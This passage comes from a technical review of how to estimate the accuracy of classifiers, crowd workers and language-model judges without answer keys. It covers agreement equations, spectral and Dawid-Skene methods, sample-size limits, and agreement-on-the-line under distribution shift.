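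The observed answers are 2.8 times as likely under the solution that started from the majority, so comparing the two would lead an observer to reject the bad one. In this small example, even a 1% chance that items 2, 6 and 9 are truly no is enough for the procedure to leave the bad solution and reach the better one. This is less reliable in larger problems. No round can make the observed answers less likely, but Parisi and colleagues point out that the procedure often stops at a local maximum, a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. A majority vote can be a poor enough starting point to cause this.

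### The spectral method

With more than three members, each trio that includes a given member provides a separate estimate of that member's reliability. Parisi and colleagues combine all pairs of members at once, using a method that needs no starting guess.

1. Calculate the covariance of every pair of members and arrange the results in a square table, with one row and one column for each member.
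2. Replace the diagonal, which shows each member's covariance with itself. A member always agrees with itself, errors included, so these entries say nothing about accuracy. The replacements are the values that fit the pattern of products in the rest of the table.
3. Find the table's leading eigenvector. This is a list of numbers, one per member, whose products with each other best reproduce the table. If errors are independent, the numbers are proportional to the members' reliabilities.
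4. Choose the sign by assuming that most members beat chance, and sort the members.

For the members with 90%, 80% and 60% accuracy, the off-diagonal entries are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Step 2 replaces the 1s on the diagonal with 0.64, 0.36 and 0.04, which gives an eigenvector in the correct ratio of 1 : 0.75 : 0.25. With the original diagonal, the ratio would be 1 : 0.98 : 0.50. The second member would look nearly as good as the first, and the weak one would look twice as reliable, relative to the best, as it really is.

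Parisi and colleagues' method only ranks the members. Jaffe and colleagues turn the ranking into accuracies, using either the triple products described above or a search. The search tries many values of b, calculates the accuracies each implies, and keeps the value that makes the observed answers most likely. They tested both approaches on ten simulated members whose errors were independent and whose accuracy on each label was between 50% and 80%. The error in b shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items, and the search was more accurate than the triple products.

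Jaffe and colleagues' real data included about 19,000 telescope readings, which ten classifiers sorted into gamma rays and background noise. Each classifier had learned from its own 200 examples. Jaffe and colleagues used the estimated accuracies to weight the votes. The weighted vote's balanced accuracy was about two percentage points higher than that of Parisi and colleagues' method, which clearly beat the plain majority vote. The improvement appeared in all 30 repetitions. This is indirect evidence that the estimates are accurate, because weights can improve a vote without being close to the true accuracies.

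### The agreement equations and a disputed solution

Platanios and colleagues work directly with agreement rates and extend their formula for pairs to larger groups. The agreement rate of any group is the probability that all its members are right plus the probability that all are wrong. N members give 2^N − N − 1 equations, one for every group of two or more. The unknowns are the error rates of these groups and of the N single members, 2^N − 1 in total. With four members, there are 11 equations for 15 unknowns.

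If members' errors are independent, every joint error rate is the product of the individual error rates, which lets us estimate the individual rates from how often members agree. For three members, the formula at the start of this section gives the solution.

Platanios and colleagues tested the method on NELL, a system that reads web pages and sorts noun phrases into categories such as fruit or city. They used three classifiers on 15 categories, each with about 20,000 labelled phrases, and used the labels only to check the results. The estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. That is a lot, because in three of the five categories the paper plots, all the error rates were below 10%. Some estimates fell outside the possible range of 0% to 50%.

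Their alternative drops the independence assumption. Among the error rates that satisfy the agreement equations, it picks those closest to independence by minimising the squared differences between each joint error rate and the product of the individual ones. With four classifiers, this reduced the average error on NELL to 0.49 points, and to 0.82 points when only 50 phrases per category were available. It also ranked the classifiers correctly in every category. The comparison with the first test is not exact, because that test used three classifiers.

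Results were weaker on brain scans of people reading a novel, where classifiers had to tell which of two passages a person was reading. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four. In 2017, Platanios and colleagues added logical links between questions. For example, if an item can't belong to two categories, answers that place it in both must include a mistake. Their estimates on four datasets were within a few percent of the true accuracies.

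Corrada-Emmanuel accepts the general agreement equations but argues that the solution for independent errors is wrong. Platanios and colleagues replace the joint error rate e₁₂ with e₁e₂, the product of two overall error rates. If errors are independent within each label, however, the joint error rate is

e₁₂ = e₁e₂ + p(1 − p)d₁d₂,

where p is the share of true yes items and d is a member's error rate on true yes items minus its error rate on true no items. The extra term is the effect of bias described in the first section, and it disappears if either member errs equally often on both labels.

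The term can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. Suppose that 30% of the items are truly yes. Members D and E each label only 30% of the true yes items correctly, but 95% of the true no items. Member F labels 90% of both correctly. The three members' errors are independent within each true label.

| Member | True accuracy | Simple formula | True balanced accuracy | Covariance method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
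| D | 75.5% | 89% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| E | 75.5% | 89% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| F | 90% | 76% | 90% | 90% |

D and E miss many of the same yes items, so they are both wrong on the same 15% of all items. The simple formula assumes this overlap is about 6%. It therefore counts much of their agreement as evidence of accuracy and ranks the best member last, even with unlimited data. The covariance method does not make this error.

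Corrada-Emmanuel is therefore right that the simple formula fails for biased members, but wrong to call the algebra fallacious. The solution of Platanios and colleagues follows from their assumption that errors are independent over the whole test.

A second argument in the same paper is weaker. The formula contains a square root, while any accuracy on a finite test is a ratio of whole numbers. Corrada-Emmanuel thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the root always worked out to such a ratio. But it must do so whenever errors are exactly independent over the whole test, because the expression under the root is then the square of θ₁θ₂θ₃. In the 90%, 80% and 60% example, that expression is 0.48 × 0.16 × 0.12 = 0.009216, which is 0.096². Errors on a real test are almost never exactly uncorrelated, and they never were in Corrada-Emmanuel's own experiments, so an irrational result means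 only that the figure is an estimate.

### From an estimate to a flag

An estimated accuracy of 75% doesn't prove that a member fails an 80% requirement, because the estimate could be low by chance. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014) make this point about online workers in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*. A worker who gets one of three tasks wrong has the same estimated error rate as one who gets ten of thirty wrong, but there is much less reason to dismiss the first.

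The confidence interval for each member's estimate from the three-member formula depends on the sampling error of the three agreement rates and on how much a small change in each rate would move the estimate. It also accounts for the fact that two rates with a member in common tend to rise and fall together. For the three members in the first example and a test of 1,000 items, the typical 95% intervals are as follows.

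| True accuracy | 95% interval without labels | 95% interval with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% to 100% | 88% to 92% |
| 80% | 73% to 87% | 78% to 82% |
| 60% | 56% to 64% | 57% to 63% |

The weak member's accuracy is the easiest to estimate, and labels would hardly improve the estimate. Its formula divides by the C value of the two strong members, which is large and therefore stable. Each strong member's formula divides by a smaller C value that involves the weak member, so a small sampling error in that value has a large effect. This difference helps in finding failing members, provided that the other members are good.

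A cautious rule flags a member only if its whole interval lies below the requirement. With an 80% requirement, this rule flags the weak member and leaves the second one undecided. If the requirement applies to each label separately, the observer can apply the same rule to the two shares from the full calculation.

Testing many members increases the risk of a false flag. If a member's true accuracy is exactly 80%, its 95% interval will lie entirely below 80% in about 2.5% of tests. With nine such members, the chance of at least one false flag could be as high as 22.5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of members. To keep the total risk at 2.5%, each member gets 0.28%, and the upper end of its interval moves from 1.96 to 2.77 standard errors above the estimate. The correction remains valid even though the members' estimates depend on the same agreement rates.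 It covers only sampling error, so it doesn't protect against false flags if the members share errors.

A much simpler rule is to flag the member that disagrees most with the majority. The members with 90%, 80% and 60% accuracy disagree with the majority on 12%, 14% and 30% of the items, so the rule correctly flags the 60% member. Disagreement with the majority always ranks three independent members correctly if each beats chance and is equally accurate on both labels. However, it can misstate how accurate they are. Measured against the majority, the 60% member appears to be 70% accurate and the 80% member 86%, so the 80% member would pass an 85% requirement that it should fail.

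Bias can also make the rule pick the wrong member, as Walter and Irwig warned. F, the best of the three members in the earlier table, disagrees with the majority on 20% of the items, while D and E each disagree with it on less than 10%. D and E are cautious and outvote F so often that the majority misses 53% of the true yes items, and F's correct answers on those items count as errors. All three members' errors are independent within each label, so the rule's mistake comes from bias alone.

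### Language-model judges

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) applies the independent-error model to 33 language-model judges and reward models (models trained to score answers). These members checked answers that another model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, wrote to reasoning and mathematics questions. The paper's system, Weaver, first converts every score to a yes or no and discards low-quality members. It then estimates the accuracy of the remaining members from their pairwise agreement. Weaver also uses labels for 1% of the questions to estimate the share of answers that are correct.

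Weaver weights each member by its estimated accuracy and picks the answer with the most support. Its accuracy exceeded that of an unweighted average of the scores by 17.1% and that of taking the model's most common answer by 13.5%. The members' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, which left plenty of room for weighting to help. Learning the weights directly from labels worked well when the whole test was labelled, but accuracy fell by 20.1% on average when only 1% of it was.

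Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared several methods on 100 random panels of five judges drawn from ten language models. The judges rated news summaries (SummEval), dialogue responses (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). The table shows the rank correlation between each method's combined ratings and human ratings, with 50 items and with the full dataset.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
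|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| Spectral weights | 0.534 / 0.556 | 0.717 / 0.708 | 0.446 / 0.435 |
| Average without the least-agreeing judge | 0.538 / 0.562 | 0.719 / 0.710 | 0.452 / 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a plain average on 50 items but better on the full datasets. On a five-point scale, it estimates 20 numbers for each judge. Ahn's own method, AGORA, uses the order of the ratings and needs only five. One measures how sharply the judge's ratings respond to quality, and the other four describe how the judge uses the scale.

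Dropping the judge that agreed least with the others did slightly better than spectral weights in all six comparisons, so on these data the simple rule is a good choice for someone who only wants a better average. The table doesn't show whether the dropped judge was the worst, because it reports results for the panel's combined ratings, not for the estimates of individual judges.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) tests the individual estimates more directly. Its method uses unlabelled comparisons to estimate how consistently each judge's preferences fit a common ranking, and treats this consistency as a measure of the judge's reliability. On SummEval, this measure had a correlation of 0.72 with the judges' performance against human ratings, so it accounts for about half of the variation in performance between judges. The estimates are therefore useful for weighting votes, but some judges will still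 rank well above or below their true place.

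## How many members and unlabelled items the estimates need

The three-member formula cannot be adapted to work with two members, and it can require anywhere from a few dozen to many thousands of unlabelled items. Both requirements follow from how much information the table of joint answer patterns contains.

### Counting equations

On yes/no items, each member has two unknown accuracies, one on items whose true answer is yes and one on items whose true answer is no. The share of items whose true answer is yes is also unknown, so N members give 2N + 1 unknowns. There are 2^N possible answer patterns, and each pattern's frequency gives one equation. Because the frequencies add up to 1, only 2^N − 1 of the equations are independent.

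| Members | Unknowns | Equations | Equations left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 | 20 |

Three members give just enough equations to solve for every unknown, apart from the label swap, and none left over to check whether the errors are independent. If the estimated probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, they reproduce the pattern frequencies exactly, even if the members share errors. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the three-member solution for medical tests and notes that the estimates have no basis when independence fails.

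In *Algebraic Ground Truth Inference*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020) tried the seven equations on three public datasets with known labels, using three classifiers on each. The table shows accuracies on the more common label.

| Dataset | Estimated accuracies | True accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 88.7%, 88.5%, 86.3% | 88.4%, 88.0%, 86.4% |
| Ring | 67.3%, 60.2%, 61.0% | 70.9%, 70.3%, 70.8% |
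| Mushroom | 94.8%, 87.7%, 73.2% | 81.4%, 79.8%, 78.2% |

On Mushroom, the solution also gave one classifier an accuracy of 100.1% on the other label. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues rightly treat this impossible value as a warning that the errors are not independent. They count Ring as a success, although one of its estimates is ten points too low. All three Ring estimates are plausible accuracies, so an observer without labels would not notice the error.

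A fourth member adds eight equations and two unknowns, which leaves six equations for testing the assumption. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) use the same number for four medical tests in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. Items with more possible answers also help. With three labels, three members have 26 equations and 20 unknowns.

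Allowing for correlated errors quickly uses up the spare equations. If each pair of members can have its own correlation on each label, four members give 15 equations for 21 unknowns, and it takes five members to have as many equations as unknowns, with 31 of each. If the members' errors can depend on each other in any way, there are 2^(N+1) − 1 unknowns and always slightly less than half as many equations.

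Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, try to get around this for three tests by alternately estimating the accuracies with the correlations fixed and the correlations with the accuracies fixed. Each step has few enough unknowns to estimate, but the whole problem still has no unique solution, and the method needs suitable starting values. Even a model with the right correlations can need a lot of data. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found in simulations that such models performed clearly better than those that assume independence. Their performance still varied, probably because the samples were too small.

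Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a solution either. Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*, call it a common mistake to assume otherwise, one that Goodman had already corrected in 1974. If one of three members guesses, for example, there are still seven equations for seven unknowns, but the guesser's answers are unrelated to the others'. That leaves three equations for the five remaining unknowns (the other two members' four accuracies and the share of true yes items).

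### Why two informative members are never enough

Adding more guessers doesn't help. In Bonald and Combes's model, if members 1 and 2 have reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ and everyone else guesses, any particular pattern of N answers has probability

(1 + θ₁θ₂)/2^N if members 1 and 2 agree

(1 − θ₁θ₂)/2^N if they disagree.

Having 48 guessers instead of one produces far more patterns, but the pattern frequencies still depend only on the product θ₁θ₂. The three-member formula also fails, because a guesser's C value with every other member is zero, so using a guesser to estimate θ₁ means dividing zero by zero.

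The two members in the first section's example agree on 66% of the items. If both beat chance, either one's accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 100%.

The product can still show that a member falls below a required accuracy. If both members were at least 80% accurate, their reliabilities would be at least 0.6, their product at least 0.36 and their agreement rate at least 68%. An agreement rate of 66% therefore means that at least one of them is less than 80% accurate. It doesn't show which one, because accuracies of 90% and 70% fit the data equally well whichever member is the more accurate. Without the independence assumption, a 66% agreement rate wouldn't show that either member falls short, since two members that are each 80% accurate can agree on as few as 60% of the items.

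### A limit that holds for every estimator

Members that do only slightly better than guessing cause nearly the same problem. Estimation is then possible in principle but requires a very large number of items. Bonald and Combes prove a lower bound on that number that holds for any estimation method.

The bound depends on how reliable each member's best peers are. Each member's value is the square root of the product of the two largest absolute reliabilities among the other members, and a is the smallest of these values across the panel. For the members with 90%, 80% and 60% accuracy, the 90% member has the smallest value because its peers have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, so a = √0.12 ≈ 0.35.

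Let ε be the largest acceptable error in any member's θ. In the hardest cases with a given a, the number of items needed grows at least as fast as

1/(a⁴ε²).

Halving ε multiplies this number by 4, and halving a multiplies it by 16. The number also grows if members skip items, because two members can be compared only on items that both answered. If each member answers a random quarter of the items, a pair shares only one item in 16, so the test needs 16 times as many items.

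The fourth power arises because the observer doesn't know the peers' reliabilities and has to estimate them from the C value of the two peers, which is about a². For a test of Q items, the sampling error in a C value is about 1/√Q, so the relative error is about 1/(a²√Q). Reducing the relative error to ε takes about 1/(a⁴ε²) items.

The proof compares two possible worlds that produce almost the same data. Here is a case with a = 0.2 and ε = 0.05. Any further members guess in both worlds.

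| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of member 1 | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy of members 2 and 3 | 60% | 61.1% |
| Agreement of member 1 with each of the others | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement between members 2 and 3 | 52% | 52.5% |

Member 1's agreement rates are the same in both worlds, because its lower reliability in World 2 exactly offsets the higher reliability of its peers. The only agreement rate that differs is the one between the two weak members, by half a percentage point. This difference takes about 100,000 items to reach three standard errors. With fewer items, an estimator that is usually right in one world must often be wrong in the other. An answer key would make the two worlds easy to tell apart, since a member with 95% accuracy has less than a 1% chance of answering 100 items without a mistake.

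If a is 0.4 instead, members 2 and 3 are about 70% accurate and roughly 6,200 items are enough, about one sixteenth as many.

The bound is more useful for understanding how the required number of items grows than for planning a test. In the first case, with the constants from Bonald and Combes's proof, it shows only that about 630 items are too few to keep the risk of a larger error below 5%. The direct calculation for that case gives a far higher number.

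The number of items needed to determine the signs of the reliabilities is a separate term that grows roughly as N/(a²b²), where b is the sum of the reliabilities. If b is positive but small, the data barely distinguish the correct signs from the wrong ones.

The proof again uses two worlds. In the first, members 1 and 2 of a ten-member panel are right 90% of the time, members 3 and 4 are right 10% of the time, and the other six are right 52.5% of the time. In the second, the two pairs swap accuracies. This changes only the agreement rates between the first four members and the other six. Member 1, for example, agrees with each of the six on 52% of the items in the first world and on 48% in the second. Choosing the wrong world misjudges the accuracy of each of the first four members by 80 percentage points, and the only evidence for telling the worlds apart is how often those four agree with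 members that barely beat chance.

For a given average reliability, the signs are easier to determine in a larger panel, because b grows with the number of members, N. Bonald and Combes find that the problem changes from hard to easy when b is about √N. For 100 members, this means an average reliability of about 0.1, or an average accuracy of about 55%.

The paper's method, triangular estimation, matches the lower bound up to constant factors and a logarithm of the number of members. For each member, it finds the pair of other members whose C value is furthest from zero and applies the three-member formula to all three. It then determines the sign for the member with the clearest evidence and uses that member's C values to determine the other signs.

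The difference between hard and easy cases also appears in their simulations, which used 50 members who each answered about a quarter of 10,000 items. Two members had a reliability of 0.9, two had −0.9, and the rest were close to guessing. With b = 1, the largest error in any θ averaged 0.06 for triangular estimation and 0.39 for ten rounds of Dawid and Skene's alternation with a spectral starting guess. With b = √50, the errors were 0.045 and 0.030 respectively, so the alternation did better once the signs were easy to determine.

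### Telling an 80% member from a 60% one

In the simplest case, an observer trying to tell whether a member is 80% or 60% accurate already knows the accuracy of one peer, perhaps from an earlier labelled test, and the two members' errors are independent. The observer then only needs enough unlabelled items to measure how often the two agree.

If the peer is 90% accurate, its reliability is 0.8. It agrees with an 80% member on (1 + 0.6 × 0.8)/2 = 74% of the items and with a 60% member on (1 + 0.2 × 0.8)/2 = 58%. The difference is 16 percentage points. The standard error of an agreement rate p over Q items is √(p(1 − p)/Q). Setting three standard errors equal to the difference, and using the midpoint of 66% for p, gives

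Q = 9 × 0.66 × 0.34/0.16² ≈ 79.

If the peer is only 60% accurate, the two agreement rates are 56% and 52%, just four points apart, and

Q = 9 × 0.54 × 0.46/0.04² ≈ 1,397.

| Accuracy of the known peer | Agreement with an 80% member | Agreement with a 60% member | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (an answer key) | 80% | 60% | 47 |
| 90% | 74% | 58% | 79 |
| 80% | 68% | 56% | 147 |
| 70% | 62% | 54% | 343 |
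| 60% | 56% | 52% | 1,397 |

A peer that is 90% accurate is a fairly good substitute for an answer key, but using one that is 60% accurate requires about 30 times as many items as using a key.

A gap of three standard errors between the two expected agreement rates is modest. If the observer sets the threshold halfway between them, each rate is only 1.5 standard errors from the threshold, and about one member in 15 falls on the wrong side. With four times as many items, this drops to about one in 700.

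The table also assumes that the peer's accuracy is known. If it isn't, the observer has to estimate it from the peer's agreement with a third member, which takes far more items when the peer is weak. Two members that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of the items, and about 13 items are enough to put that rate three standard errors above chance. Two 60% members agree on 52%, and the same test takes about 5,600 items.

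Checking accuracy requirements for each label separately takes still more items, because only items whose true label is yes show how accurate a member is on yes items. Even with an answer key, distinguishing 80% accuracy from 60% on the yes label takes 47 true yes items. If one item in ten is truly yes, the test needs about 470 items.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they plan a study of a new test. In *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010) calculated how many patients a study needs to estimate the share of sick patients that a new test detects, with a 95% interval ten percentage points wide. They assumed that the prevalence of the disease is unknown but the accuracy of the established tests is roughly known, for example between 60% and 80%.

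With one established test for comparison, 100,000 patients were too few in eight of the nine scenarios, and the ninth required 31,002. With two established tests (three in all), the required number ranged from 2,120 to 67,500. The lowest figure is for an interval that is narrow enough on average, and the highest is for one that is narrow enough in 95% of possible datasets.

Outside information reduced these numbers far more than a third test did. When Dendukuri and colleagues assumed that about 70% of the patients were sick, they needed 416 patients with three tests and 440 with two. Two members can therefore be enough if the observer already knows something about the answer key and about one of the members. When the share of sick patients was unknown, correlated errors between the two established tests raised the lowest requirement from 2,120 patients to nearly 10,000.

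### Good labels and good estimates of members

Many users of an ensemble care about the members' accuracies only as a way to get the correct answers to the items. How well they can do this depends mainly on the number of members, because each new member adds a vote on every item. A new item adds an observation of every member, which helps to estimate the members' accuracies.

Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, calculate how quickly the share of wrong labels falls as a panel grows. If the members' accuracies are known and their errors are independent, the lowest achievable error for N members is roughly e^(−NI), where p is a member's accuracy and I is the average of −ln(2√(p(1 − p))) over the members. For an error of 1%, a panel needs about 9 members with 90% accuracy, 21 with 80% or 226 with 60%. The formula overestimates the number needed when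 panels are small, and five members with 90% accuracy are enough. The number of items doesn't appear in the formula.

Gao and Zhou (2016) prove in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* that the label error of a version of Dawid and Skene's method falls exponentially with the number of members. The error in the members' estimated accuracies falls much more slowly. It is typically about √(p(1 − p)/Q), where p is the member's accuracy and Q is the number of items, which is the same as with an answer key. Once the panel is large enough to recover nearly all the labels, only more items can improve these estimates.

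A large panel can therefore give much more precise estimates of its members' accuracy. If it recovers the labels almost perfectly, the 95% interval for a member with 90% accuracy on 1,000 items is about four percentage points wide, compared with 20 for the earlier trio. Gao and Zhou's proof requires that the number of items exceed the square of the number of members and that one label be clearly more common than the other.

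An ensemble's majority vote can label items accurately even when there are too few items to estimate each member's accuracy well. If nine members with 90% accuracy answer ten items, the majority is wrong on fewer than one item in 1,000, so it almost certainly gets all ten right. But ten items are too few to estimate any one member's accuracy precisely, even if the correct answers are known. A member whose true accuracy is 80% would get at least nine of the ten right 38% of the time.

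With enough items, an observer can estimate the accuracies of three members that are each right 60% of the time as precisely as desired. But their majority vote will still be wrong on 35% of the items, and no other way of combining their answers does better.

One of Bonald and Combes's simulations shows the same pattern. Of 50 members, one was always right, two had 77.5% accuracy and the rest guessed, and each answered about a quarter of 10,000 items. With triangular estimation, the largest error in any θ averaged 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Yet 28% of the resulting labels were wrong, the same as in a vote using the true reliabilities, because about 42% of the items received no answer from any of the three informative members.

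Inferring the labels also requires less precise estimates. Gao and colleagues prove that the error of a weighted vote falls at the best exponential rate as long as the total error in the estimated weights is small compared with NI. Small errors in the weights change the result only on items where the weighted vote is nearly tied. If all members are equally accurate, a plain majority vote is optimal and needs no estimates.

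The weights matter most when a few good members are outnumbered. Gao and Zhou consider a panel of N members in which √N are always right and the rest guess, such as 100 experts among 10,000 members. A majority vote is wrong on about 16% of items however large N becomes, while the error of the weighted vote falls towards zero as N grows.

Estimated weights can also produce more wrong labels than majority voting. In Bonald and Combes's tests on six real crowdsourcing datasets, triangular estimation reduced the share of wrong labels from 14% under majority voting to 3% on the dataset with the most answers, but raised it from 10% to 38% on another.

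## Judging a model on new data by how often related models disagree

A company that deploys one model rarely has others whose errors are independent of that model's. It can easily train more versions of the same model, but these tend to make the same mistakes. The company usually has labelled data from before deployment (the old data) and wants to know how the model performs on unlabelled data that arrive later (the new data). The new data can differ systematically from the old, for example because a hospital buys a different scanner. Researchers call this a distribution shift. The methods below make assumptions about how related models disagree instead of assuming that their errors are independent.

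### Two training runs of one model

Two copies of the same network, trained with different random starting weights or with the examples in a different order, will disagree on some items. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this disagreement rate is usually close to the copies' error rate. The table shows averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

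| What differed between the runs | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training pictures only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the pictures only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Let q be the share of all possible training runs that answer yes to an item. The ensemble of runs is calibrated if, among all items with the same q, the true answer is yes for a share q of them. For example, if 90% of the runs answer yes to each item in a group, the true answer should be yes for 90% of that group. For items with two possible answers, the match follows from calibration in three steps.

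1. Two randomly chosen runs disagree if one answers yes and the other no, which has probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
2. A share q of the items are truly yes, and a random run gets these wrong with probability 1 − q. The other items are truly no, and it gets those wrong with probability q. Its error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q).
3. The two rates are equal for every q, so they are equal over the whole dataset.

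Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to any number of classes. The proof covers only the average over many runs, and they cannot fully explain why a single pair is usually enough in practice.

Calibration fixes how many errors the runs share, but it doesn't make the errors independent. For two-way items, the agreement formula gives e₁ + e₂ = d + 2e₁₂, so if the disagreement rate d equals each run's error rate, the runs share half of their errors. Two runs with 10% error then disagree on 10% of the items, while two independent members with the same error rate would disagree on 18%. An observer who saw 10% disagreement and wrongly assumed independence would estimate the error rate at 5.3%.

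### Calibration on new data

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this argument is circular. The disagreement rate is the error rate the runs would have if their vote shares matched the true label frequencies, and calculating it doesn't require the true labels. Suppose 90% of the runs answer yes to each item in a group, but yes is correct for only 70% of the items. Two runs still disagree on 18% of the items on average, while the average error rate is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34%.

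To see how often calibration fails, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the CIFAR-10 test pictures and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken pictures from another collection. On both sets, calibration was worse when the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone who has the labels can calculate the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading a draft of Kirsch and Gal's note.

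Disagreement also failed to match error in some of their own experiments. They trained networks on photographs, art, cartoons or sketches and tested them on each of the four. For networks first trained on a large general image collection, disagreement roughly matched error in most combinations, but not when the networks were then trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

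Kirsch and Gal found that error rose almost linearly with disagreement even where calibration was poor. Calibration doesn't explain this, but the relationship can still be useful if an observer can work out the line's slope and intercept.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate a network's accuracy on new data without new labels. They start from an earlier finding that, for many distribution shifts, a network's accuracy on new data is a nearly linear function of its accuracy on old data. The line is straightest on a probit scale, which turns percentages into positions on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Baek and colleagues found that when the rate at which two networks agree on new data is plotted against the rate at which they agree on old data, pairs of networks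 fall along nearly the same line. The procedure is as follows.

1. Take at least three networks and measure each one's accuracy on the labelled old data.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on the old data and on the new data.
3. Convert the agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a line through the pairs.
4. Apply this line to each network's old accuracy and convert the result back to a percentage.

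CIFAR-10.1 is a remake of the CIFAR-10 test set with newly collected pictures. Its agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205 on the probit scale. A network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at 1.645 on that scale, so the line predicts 1.205 on CIFAR-10.1, or 88.6% accuracy. The line through the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

A refined version also uses each network's own agreement rates on the new data. The table compares its average error, in percentage points, with the errors of two simpler estimates of accuracy. One, thresholded confidence, is the share of new items on which a network's confidence exceeds a level chosen on old data. The other, in the last column, is the agreement rate itself, as Jiang and colleagues' result would suggest.

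| New data | Line method | Thresholded confidence | Agreement taken as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another remake | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2, a remake of a larger test set | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images from other years (fMoW) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras in other places (iWildCam) | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

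The linear relationship does not hold on the last two datasets. On the tissue slides, old accuracy explains only 26% of the variation in new accuracy, and old agreement explains only 23% of that in new agreement. An observer without labels can see that the agreement rates are scattered and so knows not to trust the estimate. On the wildlife pictures, the networks' average confidence gave a slightly better estimate, with an error of 4.5 points, although Baek and colleagues write that their method still beats the others on these datasets.

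Even when agreement follows a clear line, accuracy may follow a different one. This is often the case for models other than neural networks, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Something similar happened with neural networks on CIFAR-10.2, where both lines fit almost perfectly but the slope is 0.84 for agreement and 0.77 for accuracy. The method's error there was more than three times its error on CIFAR-10.1, and an observer could not have detected the problem from the unlabelled data.

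*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that the line held on language tasks for models adapted from eleven base models, which ranged from 125 million to 7 billion parameters. The paper explains that the line could also have broken in this case, because models adapted from base models that learned from different data may agree too little or to varying degrees.

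The broadest comparison, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested ten methods, including agreement-on-the-line, with 1,444 models and 29 new datasets. Most methods worked well when the images were artificially corrupted, the kind of shift earlier studies had mostly used, but they generally failed on natural shifts. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes this to such estimates taking all their evidence from the model being evaluated, and adds a separate, more robust model as a guide.

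### A critic that disagrees as much as it can

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, calculate an upper limit on the error rate instead of an estimate. They train a second classifier, the critic, to give the same answers as the model on old data and different answers on new data. If the critic succeeds, it is a simple rule that fits the old data about as well as the model does, and if that rule were the true one, the model would be wrong on much of the new data. If the critic can't disagree much, the model can have a high error rate only if the true rule is more complicated than the rules the critic can learn.

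The method needs labelled old data, unlabelled new data and the model's internal features or its scores for each class. The limit is

error on new data ≤ error on old data + (critic's disagreement on new data − critic's disagreement on old data) + sampling allowance.

Suppose the model has a 5% error rate on old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old items and 22% of the new ones. The limit is 25% plus the allowance. At 99% confidence, the allowance is 3.4 percentage points with 10,000 items in each dataset and 10.7 points with 1,000.

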